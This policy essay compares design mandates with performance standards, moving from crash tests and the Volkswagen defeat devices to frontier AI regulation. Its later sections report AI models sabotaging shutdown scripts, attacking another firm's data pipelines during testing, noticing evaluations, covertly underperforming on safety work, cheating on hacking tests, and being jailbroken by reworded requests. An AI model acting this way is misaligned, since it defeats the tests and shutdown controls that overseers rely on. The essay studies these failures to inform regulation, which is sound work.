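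Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler of Yale Law School gave the best-known explanation for this result in a 1980 article, summarised in the Cato Institute's *The Clean Air Act*. They described a "clean air/dirty coal coalition" of environmentalists, who saw universal scrubbing as a way to protect clean air in the West, and eastern coal producers, who wanted to stop utilities from switching to western coal. Ackerman and Hassler argued that the rule would cost consumers tens of billions of dollars more than necessary. They also thought it would leave the air in many populous areas dirtier than the alternatives would, because midwestern utilities would keep burning cheap high-sulfur coal.

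Smith and Randle (1981), in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, replied that this criticism applied mainly to a stricter proposal from 1978. Smith worked at EPA, and Randle had recently left the agency. The final rule allowed dry scrubbing, a cheaper method that removes less sulfur, and EPA's models projected that by 1995 it would cut emissions 14 percent below what the 1971 standard would have achieved. The projected cut for the Midwest was only 3 percent, but the 1978 proposal would have increased emissions there. Their reply is fairly convincing on air quality, although it relied on cost estimates for dry scrubbers when utilities had only begun to build the first three full-scale plants that used them.

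Later evidence supports Ackerman and Hassler on cost. In 1990 Congress capped total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants and let the plants trade permits to emit, so that those that could cut emissions cheaply would cut the most. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, projected that trading would eventually save $784 million a year, in 1995 dollars, compared with holding every plant to the same emission rate, and almost $1.6 billion compared with forcing plants to install scrubbers. About half of the larger saving would therefore come from letting each plant choose how to cut emissions, even without trading.

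The actual savings may have been smaller. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, estimated that trading saved about $200 million in 2002 compared with a uniform emission rate, and regarded this as a lower bound. They did not estimate the cost of forced scrubbing. They found that among generating units the new-plant rules did not cover, the number with scrubbers rose by half between 1995 and 2002. Scrubbers evidently suited some plants, which is a good reason to permit them but not to require them everywhere.

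A scrubber mandate also kept new plants from taking full advantage of changes nobody had planned for. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, explain that railroad deregulation in 1976 and 1980 made it much cheaper to carry low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the East. Older plants could switch to this coal instead of buying scrubbers, but new plants had to have scrubbers whatever coal they burned.

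The mandate also affected research. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* used patents and plant records to study how scrubbers changed. While the law required scrubbers, inventors made them cheaper to run but did little to make them remove a larger share of pollution. Removal rates improved once plants could profit from each additional ton they cut. Manufacturers have little reason to make a safeguard work better if the law rewards companies only for having one.

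### Stability control

The US rule requiring electronic stability control is a design mandate that worked. Sensors compare where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and if the car starts to skid, a computer brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line. NHTSA adopted the rule in 2007 and phased it in until it covered all new light vehicles in the 2012 model year.

By then the agency had several years of crash records. It compared crashes before and after the change in models that had gained stability control from one year to the next. To allow for differences in how much people drove, it also counted crashes that the system could hardly affect, such as those where another vehicle hit a stationary car. Relative to this baseline, single-vehicle crashes fell by an estimated 34 percent for cars and 59 percent for sport utility vehicles. Applying its estimates to national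 crash figures, NHTSA projected that the system would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it.

This was not a randomised trial, and many early systems were in expensive cars whose owners may drive differently from other people. But comparing each model with its own earlier version removes much of that problem, and the effect was large enough that a fair amount of error would not eliminate it.

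For stability control, NHTSA had results from ordinary owners driving their own cars, which it had lacked for the interlock. Owners also had less reason to interfere, because stability control worked without any action from them. The standard allowed an off switch, but the system came back on the next time the driver started the car. To catch systems that were present but useless, NHTSA added a track test in which a machine swerves the car sharply and instruments record how soon the car stops rotating. The standard described what the system had to sense and do, and left manufacturers free to improve the hardware and software.

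A regulator can reasonably name a safeguard if ordinary use has shown that it reduces harm and an inspector can check that each installed version does the same job. Scrubbers came close to meeting these conditions because they removed sulfur, but plants could get the same result another way. When a regulator can measure the harm directly, as EPA could with sulfur dioxide, it has less reason to name a device.

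### A shutdown switch for AI

No safeguard that legislators have proposed for frontier AI has a record like stability control's. The most concrete proposal is the kill switch in the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the data pipelines of the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

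The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. Companies could choose how to build this capability, but the bill works like a design mandate because it does not require anyone to measure how well the switch performs. A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking the capability and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order.

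There is decent evidence that governments and developers can cut off customers' access to a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Commerce Department export controls had temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models a month earlier. Stopping a model that is acting on its own could be harder. A switch in the developer's data centre would stop the model from running there, but it would not stop a stolen copy elsewhere or programs the model had already planted on other people's machines.

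A model might also interfere with the switch. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, found that some OpenAI models sabotaged a shutdown script, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Those models are now old, and the script was on a computer the model could control. A sensible developer would put the switch somewhere the model cannot reach, although this gets harder as developers let AI agents run more of their infrastructure.

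A switch could comply with the bill and still be nearly useless. A company could write a script that revokes customers' access and stops its main servers, but never test it. The script might take nine hours, or miss the copies that employees use for research. The bill sets no time limit and requires no drill. The standards DHS would publish for shutting models down would be voluntary, and the bill requires an audit only after a company confirms it has carried out an order. Another clause excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency might not have broken the law.

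The power to order a shutdown could also come too late. A press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text the Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to determine that an incident had occurred. Incidents during structured testing would not count. The attack on Hugging Face might therefore fall outside the bill, though arguably the test stopped being structured once the models got out. The text is dated July 13, so its drafters probably did not have that attack in mind.

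Most of these faults are fixable. DHS could hold unannounced drills and require the last running copy to stop within a set number of minutes. Engineers can test a switch without hurting anyone, which is not true of most safeguards against catastrophe. The drills would show only whether the switch works on a model that is not resisting, so testers would need separate experiments for a model that resists.

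### Model weights and human oversight

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. A stricter law could name the protections developers must use, such as encryption, hardware keys for staff, and limits on how fast data can leave the building.

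Many of these measures have a long record in banking and defence, so there is a good case for requiring the basic ones. The evidence that they are sufficient for frontier AI is much weaker. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, listed 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and judged that developers could not yet protect them against the most capable states. A lack of known thefts is little reassurance, because weights can be copied and the theft may never be noticed. A developer could also comply with a rule requiring encryption on disk while giving hundreds of employees access to the unencrypted weights. The best available check is to hire skilled attackers to try to steal the weights, though other attackers might succeed where they fail.

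Human oversight is the weakest of these safeguards as a design mandate. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and the SAFE AI Act draft would let the government require a stated level of it from frontier developers. An inspector can easily confirm that a person has to approve an AI agent's actions, but not that the person notices the bad ones. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight those policies call for. The algorithms he considered were much simpler than frontier models, whose work is presumably harder to check.

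Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 actions during an eight-hour shift and one employee must approve each one. Even without breaks, the employee has about 14 seconds per action to judge code that may have taken the agent an hour to write. The developer would have a human in the loop and a complete record of approvals, but the employee would probably start approving actions without properly checking them. A regulator could test for this by slipping known sabotage into the queue and counting how much of it the employee caught.

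## Rules that name a result and a test

Under a performance standard, manufacturers can look for cheaper or better ways to reach the required result. But they only have to pass the test, and a product can pass without being safe or clean in ordinary use.

### How the frontal crash test works

To test a new car against the US frontal crash standard, a laboratory puts dummies with instruments in the head, neck, chest and thighs in the front seats. It runs the car straight into a rigid barrier and records the readings for 300 milliseconds. With belted dummies of average male size, the speed can be up to 35 miles per hour. A separate test without belts uses speeds between 20 and 25 miles per hour.

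The car has to pass at every speed in each range. A manufacturer that tuned its air bags for exactly 35 miles per hour would still break the law if the car failed at 28.

The head reading has to take account of time as well as force, because a skull can survive a very high acceleration for an instant but not for long. The head injury criterion (HIC) combines the two. Take any stretch of the crash lasting up to 15 milliseconds, find the head's average acceleration during it, raise that to the power of 2.5, and multiply by the length of the stretch in seconds. The HIC is the highest value that any such stretch gives:

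HIC = max { (t₂ − t₁) × [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) × ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 }

Here *a(t)* is the head's acceleration at time *t*, in multiples of *g*, the acceleration of gravity, and the integral runs from t₁ to t₂. The result must not exceed 700. An average of 60 *g* for 15 milliseconds gives about 418, which passes, while 80 *g* for the same time gives about 859, which fails. The power of 2.5 comes largely from experiments at Wayne State University, where researchers dropped cadaver heads onto hard surfaces to see what would fracture the skull.

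Chest acceleration must stay at or below 60 *g*, except for spikes totaling no more than 3 milliseconds, and the crash must not push the breastbone in by more than 63 millimeters. There are also limits for the neck and thighs.

Modern cars can pass by a wide margin. The table shows the results of one 35 mph test that NHTSA published in its consumer ratings. The passenger dummy has lower limits for most readings because it represents a small woman.

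| Measurement | Driver: result (limit) | Passenger: result (limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Head injury criterion | 460 (700) | 369 (700) |
| Chest compression, mm | 22 (63) | 15 (52) |
| Neck injury index | 0.28 (1) | 0.325 (1) |
| Neck tension, newtons | 1,212 (4,170) | 467 (2,620) |
| Highest thigh force, newtons | 1,881 (10,008) | 3,228 (6,805) |

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars comply with crash protection rules, and no official approves the cars before they go on sale. NHTSA buys some cars and tests them. If one fails, the manufacturer may have to recall the model and pay a penalty. NHTSA warns manufacturers that passing the tests in its laboratory manual does not guarantee that a car complies.

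This arrangement is fair only if a manufacturer's test and the government's test of the same car produce the same result, which they might not have done in the early 1970s.

### Chrysler v. Department of Transportation

In 1971 NHTSA issued a rule that would require "passive" protection, which works without any action by the occupants. The rule didn't name air bags, but manufacturers said nothing else could realistically meet it. From August 15, 1975, every new car would have to protect dummies in all its seats in head-on and angled crashes at 30 miles per hour, a side impact at 20, and a rollover. The limits included 60 *g* at the chest and 1,000 on an earlier version of the head formula.

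Chrysler, Ford, Jeep, American Motors and a group of importers sued. They argued first that Congress had let NHTSA require only devices that were already developed enough to install. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The court reasoned that Congress had told the agency to consider whether manufacturers had the technological ability to meet a standard, which would be unnecessary if the agency could require only existing devices. The manufacturers' reading would also have let them set the pace of improvement, as they had before the law. The agency could not demand the impossible or drive a company out of business, but it could make manufacturers spend more on safety technology than they otherwise would.

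The court also accepted NHTSA's preference for air bags over seat belts. Belts were extremely effective when people wore them, but only 20 to 30 percent wore lap belts and only 1 to 5 percent wore lap and shoulder belts together.

The court ruled for the manufacturers on the test dummy. The law required standards to be "objective", and the court took this to set three conditions for a compliance test. Repeating the test under identical conditions must give identical results, a rational procedure must be able to settle whether a car complies, and the answer must come from instruments rather than anyone's opinion.

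NHTSA had borrowed its dummy specification from a recommended practice that an engineering society had written for research. The specification allowed the neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, and the neck's stiffness affected the forces on the head. Two dummies could meet the chest specification and still record very different decelerations in the same crash. The specification also defined the head's construction too loosely. A car could therefore pass the manufacturer's test while an identical car failed the government's.

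The agency largely did not dispute this. It promised a better specification later, and said that until then it would not penalise a manufacturer whose car had passed a proper test if the dummies explained a different result in another test. The court called that promise "illusory" because NHTSA officials would have to judge whether the manufacturer had tested properly and whether the dummies explained the difference. It held that the government could require manufacturers to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for measuring it at the same time.

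Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable", and that NHTSA could issue the rule before the test was complete, as long as it supplied the complete test a reasonable time before the rule took effect. If the test had to come first, work on the air bag would have to wait for work on the dummy, although engineers could develop both together. He also pointed out that the majority's definition would rule out the rollover requirement, under which someone checks by eye whether any part of the dummy has come out of the car.

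Miller was probably right about the delay, but the majority had good reason to worry that companies would spend years on a design without knowing what would pass the test. They disagreed about who should bear the burden while the test is unfinished. The majority's rule leaves the public without the protection during that time, whereas Miller's makes the manufacturer risk building the wrong thing.

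The court's definition requires only that a test give consistent results. A dummy with a steel pipe for a neck could satisfy it if every laboratory used the same pipe. The manufacturers also argued that the dummy predicted human injuries poorly, but the court expressly declined to decide that. The court in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, a later air bag case, nevertheless described the ruling as partly about the dummies' failure to replicate the human body.

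The Sixth Circuit sent the rule back to NHTSA and told it to delay passive protection until a reasonable time after it had specified a proper dummy. The court explained in *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973) that this left the ignition interlock as the only option for the 1974 models. Without a valid dummy, NHTSA could not hold the interlocked belts to the injury limits either, so they only had to meet an older standard for things like width and breaking strength. Congress soon abolished the interlock.

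In August 1973 NHTSA adopted a dummy that General Motors had developed, and specified it with detailed drawings. The agency has replaced or added dummies several times since. For example, *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) introduced a more humanlike dummy of a six-year-old child. The performance standard for cars therefore depends on a design mandate for dummies, which, like other design mandates, can become outdated. Air bags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s, after further disputes that had little to do with the dummy.

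### Volkswagen's diesels

Volkswagen's diesels passed a repeatable emissions test by running differently during the test than on the road. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by the California Air Resources Board, explains that every vehicle sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate stating that it meets emission standards. The main test is a fixed driving sequence on rollers in a laboratory. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. The software turned the emission controls fully on for the test and reduced them during normal driving.

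The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road. The engineers fitted each car with portable instruments and drove it on five routes in California, including city streets, highways and a mountain road (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometers, to Washington State and back.

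The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometer. On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times that amount and another emitted 5 to 20 times. In the laboratory, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometer, within the limit. The third car met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on the mountain road.

The engineers had good reason to trust these readings. They ran their portable instruments alongside the laboratory's equipment, and the nitrogen oxide totals agreed to within about 10 percent. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions because emission controls work poorly when cold.

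Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and warned against generalising from three cars. After EPA accused Volkswagen, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two dirtiest cars as Volkswagens. The award for the study was only about $69,000, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, who wrote that "serendipity played a major role".

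EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the fraud involved about 590,000 cars, with emissions of up to 40 times the limit for the smaller engines and nine times for the larger ones. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. All the cars needed a certificate before they could be sold, but this requirement didn't help because the software defeated the test on which the certificate depended.

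The repairs were only partly successful. EPA and California approved modifications for most of the affected models but rejected one for manual Passats from 2012 to 2014. The settlement for the smaller engines stated that no practical modification would bring those cars fully up to the original standard, and it offered owners a buyback.

A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA said it would start screening cars for defeat devices, using driving conditions that manufacturers could not predict. But the United States still had no on-road standard for light vehicles in 2017, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017). West Virginia University had by then tested more diesels and found that on the road they emitted 3 to 20 times the laboratory limit.

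The European Union went further and made an on-road test part of approval from 2017. It had been preparing one before the scandal, and ICCT (2014) had assembled measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips. In the new test, a car with portable instruments drives through ordinary traffic, which is much harder for software to recognise than a fixed drive on rollers. Since then, roadside measurements in several European cities have found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from newer diesels. The rule therefore reduced actual pollution and not just test results, although its early version let cars emit about twice the laboratory limit on the road.

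### Carbon dioxide in the laboratory and on the road

Carmakers could get unrealistically low carbon dioxide figures without secret software because Europe's old laboratory test had a gentle driving pattern and allowed favorable choices, such as starting with a fully charged battery. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a review, estimated a gap of about 40 percent between official and real emissions in 2015. It put the contribution of leeway in the test procedure at 10 to 20 percent. Other causes included driving style, traffic, wind and hills.

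ICCT has tracked the gap for more than a decade, mostly using fuel records that drivers post on a German website. It found that cars' real emissions were on average 4 percent above their official values in 2001 and about 37 percent above them in 2016. In 2009, the EU began setting carbon dioxide standards for new cars based on the official laboratory values. According to ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (2024), the official emissions of cars on the website fell by 19.5 percent between 2009 and 2022, but their real emissions fell by only 5.8 percent.

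A more realistic laboratory test began to replace the old one in 2017. It cut the gap to about 8 percent for 2018 cars, but the gap grew to 14 percent by 2022. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, used better data, from the fuel meters that the EU has required in new cars since 2021. Across about 8 million cars, they found that the gap for those without a plug rose from 18 percent in 2021 to 19 percent in 2023. Drivers' own records showed a gap of only 11 to 12 percent for the same years, perhaps because people who log their fuel drive more carefully.

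The trend is not entirely clear. TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, found from fuel-card records that the gap shrank from 2018 to 2022 and started growing only after that. Transport & Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion*, a campaign paper citing European Commission evidence, also argues that manufacturers deliberately raised their figures when the new test arrived. Later targets would be percentage cuts from those figures, so higher figures made the targets easier to meet. If so, the small gap in 2018 was partly another result of gaming.

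Plug-in hybrids are a much worse case. Their official emissions value assumes that owners drive a certain share of the distance on the battery. Suppose a hybrid emits 150 grams per kilometer on gasoline and nothing on electricity. If the test assumes 80 percent electric driving, the official value is 30 grams. An owner who drives only 30 percent of the distance on electricity emits 105 grams, three and a half times as much, even if the laboratory measured the engine perfectly. Díaz and colleagues found that the average real-world emissions of plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 were about five times the official value.

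Regulators know about this problem but have been slow to fix it. They corrected the assumed electric share in 2025 and should do so again in 2027, but a draft proposal would suspend later corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). The Commission also has to assess a mechanism that would hold manufacturers responsible if the gap keeps growing. Such a mechanism would remove much of the incentive to design cars around the test.

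So far the new laboratory test has made the emissions figures more accurate without making gasoline and diesel cars much cleaner. Between 2018 and 2023, official emissions from new cars fell by 28 percent and estimated real emissions by 15 percent. Nearly all of the fall in real emissions came from electric cars. Díaz and colleagues estimate that without them the fall was 1 percent.

### Strengthening one side of the car

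IIHS's small-overlap test, which at first struck only the driver's side, produced a similar problem without any misleading figures. In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings for driver protection. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough to earn a good rating for passenger protection.

Two of the seven, the Toyota RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue, had visibly different structures on the left and right. On the passenger's side, the RAV4 would have rated poor and the Rogue marginal. The manufacturers had broken no rule, and an engineer with a limited budget might reasonably protect the driver first, because every car on the road has a driver. But someone buying a car with a good rating would probably have assumed that the rating covered both front seats.

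IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings the next year, and 10 of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. The fix was quick and seems to have worked. It helped that IIHS ratings are voluntary, so the institute could add a test without writing a regulation or defending it in court. NHTSA has to go through formal rulemaking and meet the legal requirement of objectivity whenever it changes its crash standard.

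### When a performance standard works

A regulator needs a reason to believe that a better test result will mean less harm outside the laboratory. For crash tests, physics provides that reason. A blow that breaks a skull in a laboratory will also break one on a highway, and engineers can calculate roughly what will happen at speeds nobody has tested. The theory is incomplete, since the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) does not account for the twisting of the head, which can also injure the brain. But it is a far better basis for a test than the assumption about how often people charge their hybrids, or the hope that a drug that improves a laboratory measurement will also prolong life.

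The product also has to behave in the test as it does in use. A steel frame can't change how it behaves because it is being tested, but a car with sensors and software can, sometimes without its maker intending to cheat. Some cars switch off an air bag when they do not detect a person in the seat, and they might not recognise a dummy. The US crash standard requires the makers of such cars to give NHTSA a way to bypass the sensor. AI models that can detect when they are being evaluated pose a harder version of this problem.

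Even if a product cannot detect the test, its designer may know exactly what the test will involve. Regulators can make this knowledge less useful by testing across a range of conditions, as the crash standard does with speed, or by keeping some conditions secret. But secrecy makes it harder for manufacturers to know in advance whether their products will pass, which was the manufacturers' complaint in *Chrysler*. A reasonable compromise is to publish the range and the pass mark, and choose the particular test at random.

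Regulators can use records from ordinary use to check whether a test still measures the right thing. Researchers can compare car models by their fatal crashes because police reports usually identify the car. But nobody can trace a case of asthma to a particular Volkswagen, and the cars were on sale for about five years before West Virginia University reported its emissions measurements. Where harm is hard to trace, regulators need to measure the product itself while people are using it, as fuel meters in European cars now do.

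Finally, a regulator learns from failures, so they have to be frequent enough to study and small enough for society to survive. The air bag deaths, though terrible, met both conditions. Rare disasters give much less information. If 20 plants of a new kind each run for a year without an accident, a regulator can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly accident risk above about 14 percent per plant. Where one failure could kill thousands of people, a regulator can't wait for a record like the one that improved crash tests, and has to rely much more on theory and on measurements that don't require a disaster.

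## Whether the safety of an AI model can be tested to a threshold

A performance standard for frontier AI, like any other, would need to specify a hazard, a measurement and a level. Legislators can already define the hazard for the worst kinds of misuse, as the July FRONTIER text did. The measurement is much harder, because there are no past catastrophes to check an AI test against. A regulator would need some other reason to believe that a model that passes is safe.

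### Crash tests and causal theory

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is currently no such reason to expect an AI model's results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring models, to hold in untested conditions. It compares benchmarks with crash tests. If a car protects its occupants at 100 kilometers per hour, engineers expect it to protect them at lower speeds too, because they have a causal theory of roughly how speed, deceleration and the car's structure determine injuries.

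Nobody has a theory like that for large AI models. A model bases its answers on billions of correlations it picked up in training, and it can get a test question right because of an accidental feature of the wording. Its score measures how it did on those questions as they were worded, and we can only guess how it would do on others. We also can't say how far off the guess might be, because nobody knows which variables affect the answer.

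Trivial changes to the format of a request can change a model's safety score. Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from AIRBench, a benchmark that counts a model as safe if it refuses. They used software to put each request in 20 formats, changing such things as capital letters, punctuation or the introductory sentence but not the request itself. They gave every version to 11 models, and another AI model judged the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score differed by at least 5 percent between the best and worst formats, and for Mixtral 8x7B it differed by as much as 20 percent. Qwen2-7B refused to help smuggle cocaine in one format and gave advice on recruiting couriers in another.

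If a law set the pass mark at 80 percent refusals, a model whose score ranged from 70 to 90 percent across question formats would pass or fail depending on the format the tester chose. The range probably also understates the effect of format, because it compares averages. The average stays the same if a change of format makes a model refuse ten requests it used to answer and answer ten it used to refuse.

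These were small models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and today's frontier models may well be less sensitive to formatting. A regulator could also require a model to pass in every format, much as the US crash standard requires a car to pass at every speed in a range. But a regulator can only do this for factors that someone has already identified. The language of the request, the length of the conversation before it and the tools the model can use might also matter, and without a theory of what affects a model's behaviour, a regulator could not know whether the list was complete.

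The comparison makes car safety testing look slightly more reliable than it is. An air bag tuned for one speed can perform badly at a lower one, and regulators who understood the physics still overlooked children who sat too close to the bag. The physics did help them explain the deaths that followed and decide what to measure next. Regulators don't always require a theory, though, and they approve drugs on the basis of randomised trials even when nobody is sure how the drug works.

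Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators classify applications by risk instead of relying on benchmarks. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would need a human to check the system's work, and low-risk uses would need warnings to users. This might suit a hospital, if the human does check. But it does little about the worst dangers of frontier models, because someone using a model to build a weapon will not arrange for human oversight.

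### Counting failures without a theory

A regulator that can put an upper bound on how often a model fails may not need to know why it fails. Levy and Perl (2026) build a certification scheme on this idea in *Bounding the Black Box*. Perl also co-wrote *Beyond Benchmarks*, whose criticism the newer paper accepts. Under the scheme, a public authority first fixes an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs that the guarantee covers. The developer then samples from that range, and the system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit. The authority has to commit publicly to a maximum failure rate, and neither the EU's AI Act nor the July FRONTIER text sets one.

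The simplest version of the statistics needs only a count. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of the relevant requests, and a tester draws *n* of them at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 percent for some value of *p*, a clean result rules out that value, and every higher one, with 95 percent confidence. The boundary lies where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

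Three hundred trials without a failure show that a model's failure rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
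| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

Three million trials are affordable if each is one question that software can mark. At 5 cents a question, they would cost $150,000. If each trial is a long task for an AI agent that costs $50, they would cost $150 million. A threshold of one failure in a million may also not be strict enough, because a model that received 100 million dangerous requests a year would still comply with about 100 of them.

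Levy and Perl use a more elaborate method, which they illustrate with the camera system of an automatic brake. A tool called RoMA makes many versions of an image, such as one of a pedestrian, each with small random changes such as glare or noise. For each version, it records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rated most likely. It then fits a bell curve to those figures and uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. A second tool averages the results over many images and adds a margin for sampling error.

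Fitting a bell curve lets the tester estimate how often rare failures occur without observing them. In one check on small aviation networks of 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates came within 1 percent of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. When language models are tested with random typing errors, the figures often do not follow a bell curve, and in those cases the formal guarantee does not hold. The estimates can still be close. In one test, RoMA estimated a model's robustness at 94.44 percent, when the true figure was 94.61 percent.

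Levy and Perl propose a limit for the brake of one failure in a billion hours of operation, which they borrow from aviation. An error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion. A method can estimate common failures very well and still provide almost no reliable information about extremely rare ones.

The margin for sampling error, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, is a bigger obstacle. At 99 percent confidence the margin is √(ln 100 / 2n), so reducing it to one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A laboratory that processed a million images a second would need 73,000 years. Simply counting failures would support the same limit at the same confidence after 4.6 billion trials without one, which the laboratory could finish in 77 minutes. Hoeffding's margin is so wide because it shrinks only with the square root of *n* and does not depend on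 how rare the failures are. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is very conservative. They present the brake as a proof of concept and have not certified a real one.

A better formula would fix this, so the reply to *Beyond Benchmarks* succeeds for a narrow device in a well-defined setting. A regulator doesn't need to understand the network inside a brake's camera to certify that the camera rarely misses pedestrians. Whether the same approach works for a frontier model depends on what the trials are a sample of.

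### Attackers, new uses and models that notice the test

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the trials are independent, random draws from the situations in which the model will be used. Attackers do not choose their wordings at random. Suppose one wording in a trillion gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tried three million random wordings would almost certainly miss it, and would correctly report a failure rate below one in a million. Once an attacker finds that wording and posts it online, the failure rate among people who want to misuse the model is close to 100 percent.

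Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certificate and warn that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. Excluding attacks is reasonable for a brake, where hazards such as sunlight are not deliberate, but it leaves out most of the hazard when the concern is weapons assistance.

Testers can recruit attackers instead. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, pays prizes to members of the public who get models to break their rules. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3 percent of attempts against the toughest model in its November 2026 contest succeeded, as did 11.4 percent of those against the weakest. If every attempt on a model had the same chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker would need 231 attempts for an even chance of breaking the toughest model and six for the weakest.

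A success rate per attempt, however, mixes experts with novices. Of the 4,508 contestants Gray Swan counted, only 1,179 succeeded in any attack. A standard might do better to specify how many hours a model must withstand attacks by a skilled team, since that at least measures the time a serious attacker would need.

Many tests also contain fewer independent trials than they seem to. Each model in the *Beyond Benchmarks* experiment answered 3,200 questions, but these were 160 requests in 20 formats. If a model had refused them all, the 3/*n* rule would put its failure rate below 0.1 percent counting each question as a trial, or below about 2 percent counting only the 160 requests. The 2 percent figure is probably closer to the truth for untested requests.

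A sample can also stop being representative after the test. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate whenever the developer materially updates the system or its domain of use changes. That would be workable for carmakers, but developers of general-purpose models keep adding tools and customers keep finding unexpected uses, so a certificate would soon be out of date.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's diesels did, more trials only show more precisely how it behaves in tests. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, but an AI model could learn it in training without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026)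 that overseeing frontier models is getting more difficult. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

Models also cheat on capability tests. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, all five frontier models took banned shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models described this as wrong less than half the time.

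*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how far cheating distorts test scores. The study gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. In the other passes they cheated, for example by finding published solutions online or reading the answer from the testing software's files. Explicit warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning.

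For a limit on hacking ability, this error favors caution, because the raw scores overstate the models' ability. But a regulator would not know the size of the error without an audit, and even an audit could underestimate it. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that its review of transcripts may overlook some cheating, and AISI treats its own counts as lower bounds.

### What recent tests have measured

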